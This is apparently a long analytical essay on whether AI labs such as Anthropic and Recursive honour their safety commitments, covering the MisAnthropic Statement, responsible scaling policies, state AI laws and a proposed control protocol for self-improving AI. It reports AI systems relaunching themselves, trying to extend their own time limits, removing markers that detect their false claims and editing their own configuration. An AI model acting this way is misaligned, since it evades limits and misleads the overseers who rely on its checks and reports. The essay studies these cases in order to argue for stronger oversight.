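*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns of AI that could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it. The signatories conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and call on people to resist what they call a "reckless attempt to amass power" for everyone's supposed benefit. The Future of Life Institute's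 press release quotes a line about a "reckless bid for technological dominance" that isn't in the published text.

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel prize-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, also signed. Some signatories want opposite things. Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so Verdon is unlikely to object to speed itself. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety says the signatories share a fear of any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

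People who think they are the careful ones always have a reason to want more power, and every success gives them more to justify. This is an objection to the careful-leader argument itself, and it would apply even if Anthropic had never sped up AI development.

The statement is weaker evidence than its list of names suggests. Mathematicians and novelists have no special knowledge of how Anthropic affected its rivals, and the statement includes no estimate of how AI would have developed without the company. Its factual charges are mostly fair. Anthropic did give up its promise to pause unilaterally, and it did tell investors that approaching self-improvement could extend its advantage. But Tegmark is wrong to call that pitch private, since anyone could watch the video.

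Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement publicly, but companies have legal reasons to say little around a share sale, so its silence doesn't mean much. Amodei had come closest to an answer two months earlier, when he wrote that refusing to build would leave AI to others, and that Anthropic had put caution before speed and called for regulation even when people accused it of exaggerating the danger. This explains why Anthropic exists, and it is consistent for Amodei to call for everyone to slow down while Anthropic continues to build until they do, though a group on the lower of Parfit's two peaks would behave in the same way.

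Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, addresses this point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted as So8res. He says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a deadly technology because you would do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. By that standard, a public essay, support for SB 53 and an invitation to METR all count for something, though they count for less when the company also circulates a federal bill that safety advocates consider too weak.

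### The world without them

Nobody can observe what would have happened if these companies had never existed. If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful or helped it go faster. Amazon and Google, both large investors in Anthropic, wanted a strong alternative to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and would probably have funded another company to build one. Universities might have done Anthropic's research on how neural networks work, using smaller models.

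This problem affects some of the evidence less. When a rival responds to a particular event within weeks, as Google did to ChatGPT, it's reasonable to think the event caused the response. The spread of safety frameworks after September 2023 is nearly as good as evidence of cause. Long trends in revenue and capability are much weaker evidence, because they have too many other causes.

These examples are also subject to selection bias. Anthropic and OpenAI are well known because they kept up with the race, and a careful company that chose to fall behind would leave less of a record. Connor Leahy, one of the statement's signatories, co-founded and ran Conjecture, a small AI company that set out to work on safety. He now works for a group that campaigns for limits on AI.

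The premise that careful leaders make superintelligence turn out better is the hardest to test, because nobody has built superintelligence yet. A company can publish excellent safety research for ten years and still build something it can't control.

### A later start for Recursive

Recursive is joining a race that is already under way. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026. By late August, its typical researcher was using about $600 worth of coding agents a day, up from almost nothing in February, according to a company chart that Willison reproduces. Recursive probably can't speed up the race as much as OpenAI did in 2022. Gan's model also shows a smaller effect from later competitors, with a fourth laboratory adding much less risk than a third does.

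The same facts reduce Recursive's chance of leading. Anthropic's share sale raised almost 200 times the value of Recursive's entire computing deal with Amazon. Anthropic did catch up with OpenAI from a small start, but its founders had just built the most advanced language model in the world, and few others were trying. Recursive needs to use computing much better than its rivals do, and it hopes open-endedness will make that possible.

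If it is, the larger companies will want it too. They could copy the idea and run it on far more chips, and Recursive might then speed up the race considerably without ever leading it. A small company that mainly sells its ideas about capabilities can't easily argue that its entry changes little.

Recursive could still influence how others build self-improving AI, as Anthropic influenced safety policies when it was well behind. To do that, it would have to publish precautions that its competitors want to adopt, and some precautions are harder to adopt than others. OpenAI published its own safety policy about three months after Anthropic's, not much longer than Google took to answer ChatGPT. But Google had to build a working product, while OpenAI only had to write a document that it could revise later.

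## Written commitments: what binds the researchers who make the argument

People who make the careful-leader argument ask the public to trust them with a dangerous technology, partly on the grounds that they worry about it. A binding commitment would give outsiders something firmer to rely on, but critics complain that proponents seldom offer one.

Four questions help to test this complaint:

1. Does the promise have a stated trigger, so that everyone knows when it applies?
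2. Does it require a particular action?
3. Can an outsider check whether the trigger has occurred and the action has followed?
4. Does breaking the promise cost anything beyond embarrassment?

The statement "We take safety seriously" meets none of the four criteria. A company would meet them all if it signed a contract to stop training whenever its AI exceeded a certain score on a hacking test, let an auditor run the test, and agreed to pay a large penalty if it kept training anyway.

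### What the researchers have promised

In 2019 Clune wrote that each AI-GA scientist "must take precautions" to make the research safe, and that they should stay in constant contact with safety researchers. He didn't say which precautions to take, or what to do if they failed. Because he was describing a process that might get out of control before its builder noticed, it would have helped to name a warning sign at which researchers should stop.

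His later papers are more specific about precautions. In the 2024 paper on The AI Scientist, he and his co-authors report that the program rewrote its own code in ways they hadn't expected. In one run it kept relaunching itself until somebody stepped in. In others it ran out of time and tried to extend the time limit instead of making its code faster. The team had run it with few restrictions, but advised users to isolate it from the rest of the computer and limit its internet access.

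A year later, Clune and a partly different team ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in an isolated environment with strict time limits, and kept a record of how each version descended from earlier ones. They improved their precautions voluntarily, but describing what they did in one experiment doesn't restrict what they do in the next.

The public code for The AI Scientist has a licence that requires anyone who writes a paper with the program to disclose the AI's role. This requirement is legally binding on users, but it does not restrict what the developers build.

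The strictest promise from this group was Yamada and colleagues' plan to withdraw their AI-written workshop papers. The team specified what they would do and under what condition, and the organisers could check whether they did it. Clune and his colleagues can therefore make this kind of promise, at least when they give up little by keeping it.

Clune's promises on behalf of Recursive are much looser. He writes in his 2026 essay that the company will prioritise safety and alignment and "scale those efforts as needed" as the technology grows more powerful. This is almost a conditional commitment, since more power is supposed to bring more safety work, but Recursive alone decides how much is needed. Recursive's home page has only "Throughout, we will prioritize safety". Nobody could show that the company had broken this promise, because Recursive doesn't say there what safety takes priority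 over.

Sheth and colleagues argue that the builders of an open-ended system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety all at once. They mostly assert this rather than prove it, but the trade-off is useful to keep in mind when reading Recursive's home page, which offers all three as the fastest path to superintelligence, endless innovation and safety. A promise to prioritise safety would mean more if the company said how much speed it would give up.

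Recursive doesn't appear to have published a safety policy by early December 2026. It may have internal rules, and a company with a few dozen staff has many other things to write. But it could start from the sample safety framework that METR's *Published company policies* offers developers whose models are behind the frontier, though METR says the sample is only illustrative.

A policy matters more now than it did at the launch. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and AI agents built the Flint coding model in under four months. The company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, helped develop nearly every part of it by proposing ideas, testing them and using the results to decide what to try next. Recursive now wants a research process that improves with each model it produces. This is the loop people worry about, and agreeing on what should stop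 it would be easier now than once it is running well.

Anyone can download Flint and adapt it, and Recursive can't turn off the copies. Socher's assurance that a company will turn off an AI that doesn't do what people want therefore doesn't cover them. A coding model that fits on a laptop is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but Recursive would be just as unable to recall a much stronger one. The company could promise not to release downloadable models above a certain level of capability, and outsiders could easily check whether it kept that promise.

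### What Clune and others have asked for

Clune has supported much stricter rules for the industry. With 24 others, he co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024), the *Science* paper he cites in his essay. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also says governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear.

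Until such laws exist, Bengio and colleagues want major AI companies to publish "if-then" commitments. A company would state which safety measures it will take if it finds particular dangerous capabilities in its systems, in enough detail for independent experts to scrutinise.

Clune deserves credit for asking governments to prepare to halt development, which someone who only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. But he has endorsed a standard that his own company doesn't seem to meet. Recursive could reply that it isn't yet a major AI company, which is a fair reading of the paper. But that is a poor reason to wait, because an if-then commitment takes little effort to write and the founders say they expect to build superintelligence.

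Sheth and colleagues make similar demands for open-ended AI in particular. They want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, companies to test their oversight rigorously and assess catastrophic risks with outsiders, and the public to have a say. They first circulated their paper in 2025 under another title, and in the 2026 title they say that safety must come before deployment. They also say they don't want to constrain development broadly.

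Deployment may be the wrong place to draw the line for self-improving AI. A system like the Eureka Machine works inside the company and could help design many generations of successors without ever going on sale. Elsewhere in the paper, Sheth and colleagues say people should address the risks before further development, a standard that fits this case better.

Their proposed "complexity budget", which caps how much each new product of an open-ended system may differ from the last, could supply the missing trigger. A company could promise to stop and wait for a reviewer whenever a change exceeded the cap. They also report that OpenClaw, an AI agent, scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later, and a self-improving research system could make many changes in that time.

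Other researchers think it is too early for much of this. The magazine Foom asked the organisers of the first formal workshop on recursive self-improvement, held at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026, why they had said so little about safety in their proposal and website. Mingchen Zhuge, the main contact, agreed that they could make their emphasis on safety clearer. But he said the field was at an early stage and the organisers wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. He added that safety research would be "very welcome".

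David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Foom that the research was "unconscionable" and that people were treating it like an obscure mathematical problem. Krueger and Clune both co-wrote the *Science* paper, so people who agree about the dangers and even the rules can still disagree about whether to do the research.

Zhuge's answer is partly reasonable, since a workshop can't regulate a field and he wasn't claiming that careful people should lead it. But he didn't say what would have to happen before it was no longer "too early", and that claim needs a trigger as much as any promise does. The organisers could have asked everyone who submitted a paper to describe their precautions without anyone losing a lead.

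### What stronger promises have required

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise fits the careful-leader argument unusually well, because people who only want somebody careful to build it first should be happy to make this promise.

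OpenAI has never publicly acted on its charter's commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, so it could always find that none did. Perhaps the nearest it came was in November 2023, when its board had just dismissed Sam Altman and reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger. The merger didn't happen, and Altman returned within days.

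Anthropic's original policy went further because it could have stopped the company's own work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In March 2025 Anthropic set two separate thresholds for AI research. The lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

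The policy did affect Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger filters because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But the policy never made Anthropic pause, and on 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with a version without the promise to pause even if competitors didn't. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make such commitments unilaterally while competitors were racing ahead.

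Less than nine months later, on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The visible result was a disclosure to investors. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it had adequate safeguards, which it may have had. But it had removed the pause requirement before reaching the point where a pause might have mattered most.

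The Future of Life Institute accuses Anthropic of removing key tripwires for recursive self-improvement. The accusation is fair with regard to the pause, but the policy still has some force. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports and rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. METR's criticisms of two of those reports suggest that outside reviewers can be quite independent. Reviewers can't make the company stop, though their criticism can embarrass it.

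Anthropic's leaders also backed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the first day's list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Dario Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

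The petition's signatories don't promise to do anything differently. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, said that building the ability to slow down is separate from deciding whether to use it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. If they did, the petition might lead to commitments that bind its signatories.

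The petition may already have done some good by showing AI workers what their rivals think. In the market experiments, people overestimated how selfish the others were. A list of more than a thousand people who want the option of slowing down could correct a similar mistake among AI workers. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, similarly wrote in his comment that coordination becomes possible once everyone can see that the others want to slow down too.

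Some open-endedness researchers signed, including Edward Hughes, who led the 2024 paper that defined open-endedness and is now chief scientist of Inherent, a small London laboratory. He commented that pacing progress towards automated AI research would allow time to understand how it will change society. Inherent's chief executive also signed, which shows that a small company can take part. Adrien Ecoffet, who now works at OpenAI, signed too. Nobody who named Recursive as their employer appears to be on the first day's list, though people from Recursive may have signed later.

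The table scores these promises on the four questions. The scores are rough judgements, and California's law is there for comparison.

| Promise | Stated trigger | Required action | Outside check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clune, 2019 paper | No | Vague | No | No |
| *The AI Scientist*, safety section | No | Advice to users | No | No |
| *Darwin Godel Machine*, safety section | No | Precautions for one experiment | No | No |
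| Yamada and colleagues, plan to withdraw papers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clune, 2026 essay | Vague | Vague | No | No |
| Recursive, home page | No | Vague | No | No |
| OpenAI, Charter | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Yes | Yes | Little | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy | Yes | Reports and reviews | Partly | Little |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No | None for signatories | No | No |
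| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The complaint about commitments is therefore mostly right about Recursive but less so about Anthropic, which made a serious promise and then withdrew it. Written promises are still useful, because critics could not have held Anthropic to account without one. GovAI also points out that company policies like this one became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

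### Whether the new laws reach Recursive

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, where much of the danger from self-improvement lies. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

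Both laws require only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework. Recursive almost certainly falls below that threshold. It has raised more than $500 million, but investment isn't revenue, and the company gives Flint away.

The laws also target models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or small chunk of text. Flint uses 2.5 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would need about 6,700 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Developers usually train on tens of trillions.

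A larger model could exceed the threshold. If an hour on a suitable chip costs $2 and the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Recursive's whole $410 million deal with Amazon would buy about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company used most of those operations on one model, it would have some lighter duties in California, such as reporting critical incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a framework until its revenue passed $500 million.

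A company might also make fast progress on self-improvement by running thousands of small experiments, none of which produces a model large enough for the law to cover. Legislators chose these limits to spare small companies the paperwork, which makes sense if danger grows with size, but less so for a company that plans to find methods that get more out of each chip.

Large companies keep some freedom too. California can fine large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, but they can rewrite those frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause would probably have been legal. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

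Recursive could follow California's rules before it has to. It would then have a published framework and a deadline for reporting incidents, and it could put both in a contract with its investors so that breaking either had consequences.

### Promising to stop if others do

The usual defence of weak commitments is that a careful company that binds only itself loses the lead to careless ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

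That is a serious objection to a promise to stop outright, at least for a leading company. It is weaker for Recursive, which has no lead to lose and would give up only its chance of catching up if it stopped. The objection also barely applies to outside checks. A company wouldn't fall far behind by letting auditors in, reporting its accidents and naming the results that would end a particular experiment.

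A conditional commitment solves most of the remaining problem. Suppose two companies each value racing together at 1, stopping together at 3, racing while the other stops at 4, and stopping while the other races at 0. A company that promises to stop whatever happens may end up with 0. If it promises to stop only when the other has made the same promise, it gets 3 if the other promises and 1 if the other refuses. It would have got 1 anyway without promising, so the promise can't leave it worse off.

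A conditional promise works only if both companies keep it. Once both have signed, either could gain by secretly carrying on, because continuing while the other stops is worth 4 and stopping together is worth 3. They need an inspector who can detect cheating and a penalty larger than that gain of 1. Without an outside check, each company would again fear that the other was continuing in secret.

Some American states already use a promise of this kind. Under the National Popular Vote compact, each member state agrees to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the members together hold a majority of all electoral votes. A state that joins early gives up nothing until then. The weakness is that the condition may never be met. Maryland joined in 2007, and the compact still doesn't have enough members to take effect.

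Anthropic has said something similar about AI. In June 2026 it supported a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions", according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company also called for a way to verify that everyone had slowed down. This statement of support is a good start, but every laboratory could say the same for years while waiting for the others. Anthropic could go further by signing a document that names the companies it is waiting for and the inspector it would accept, and that takes effect when those companies sign too.

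*Time* reported a different condition in the February policy. Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This answers the objection, since a company that is ahead can wait a little without losing its lead. But the company itself judges whether both are true, just as OpenAI does under its Charter.

Conditional commitments would also show who really relies on the inevitability argument, because someone who builds self-improving AI only because others will has no reason to refuse a verified promise to stop when the others stop. Even Socher, who objects to an equal slowdown, could make such a promise on the condition that the leader waits for the others to catch up.

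### Promising to stop if something goes wrong

A company can also promise to stop when a danger sign appears, whatever its rivals do. The company gives up very little by promising this if the sign never appears. If it carries on after the sign appears, it is no longer the careful alternative it claimed to be.

Choosing the sign is the hard part. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Until people can answer such questions, any threshold for the whole process will be partly a guess.

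Smaller warning signs are easier to specify. Clune's team caught a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removing the markers used to detect its false claims. Recursive could promise that if its research system tampers with the tests used to evaluate it, the company will stop the run, keep the records and tell an outside reviewer within three days. This promise wouldn't cover every danger, but an outsider could verify whether the company kept it.

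The most detailed proposal for governing such systems comes from Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*. They think a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major country agrees to it and can verify it, and they see no such agreement coming. That's a little too pessimistic about partial restraint, since in Gan's model even one laboratory's restraint lowers the risk. But their plan would be useful with or without a moratorium. It works like this:

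1. The AI does its research in a sealed environment and can act on the outside world only through a single gateway. The gateway is ordinary software, which records every action and can block it.
2. People sort the expected actions by risk beforehand. Routine work goes ahead at full speed. For anything harder to reverse, such as changing how the next model will learn, the developer needs a written case and human approval.
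3. A second AI from the same company checks each action before it happens. Because it may share the first one's blind spots, an AI from a different company also has to approve everything that isn't routine.
4. The other company's AI reports to an outside panel, which reports to a government body and can bypass the developer's board.
5. Any of the monitors can freeze the work immediately, but only a person from the outside panel can unfreeze it. A person also has to approve every new generation of the AI.

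Ginns and colleagues tried the plan on five imagined incidents, based on what AI systems have done in real experiments, and concluded that it would stop three of them before they took effect. This is weak evidence, because the designers were testing their own plan on paper. The plan also requires a developer to show its research to a rival's AI, which few developers would accept unless the law required it. The human approvals could become a formality if the AI proposed changes faster than people could understand them.

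Still, the plan would meet the tests for a trigger, an action and an outside check, and a law could add a penalty for breaking it. It also largely avoids handing over the lead, because the developer slows down only for the steps that are hardest to undo.

Recursive could adopt parts of it now by building the gateway, requiring a person to approve each new generation, and giving an outside panel the sole power to restart a frozen run. If Socher is right that the company has enough control over its technology, the panel would rarely need to use that power, and Recursive would lose very little by granting it.
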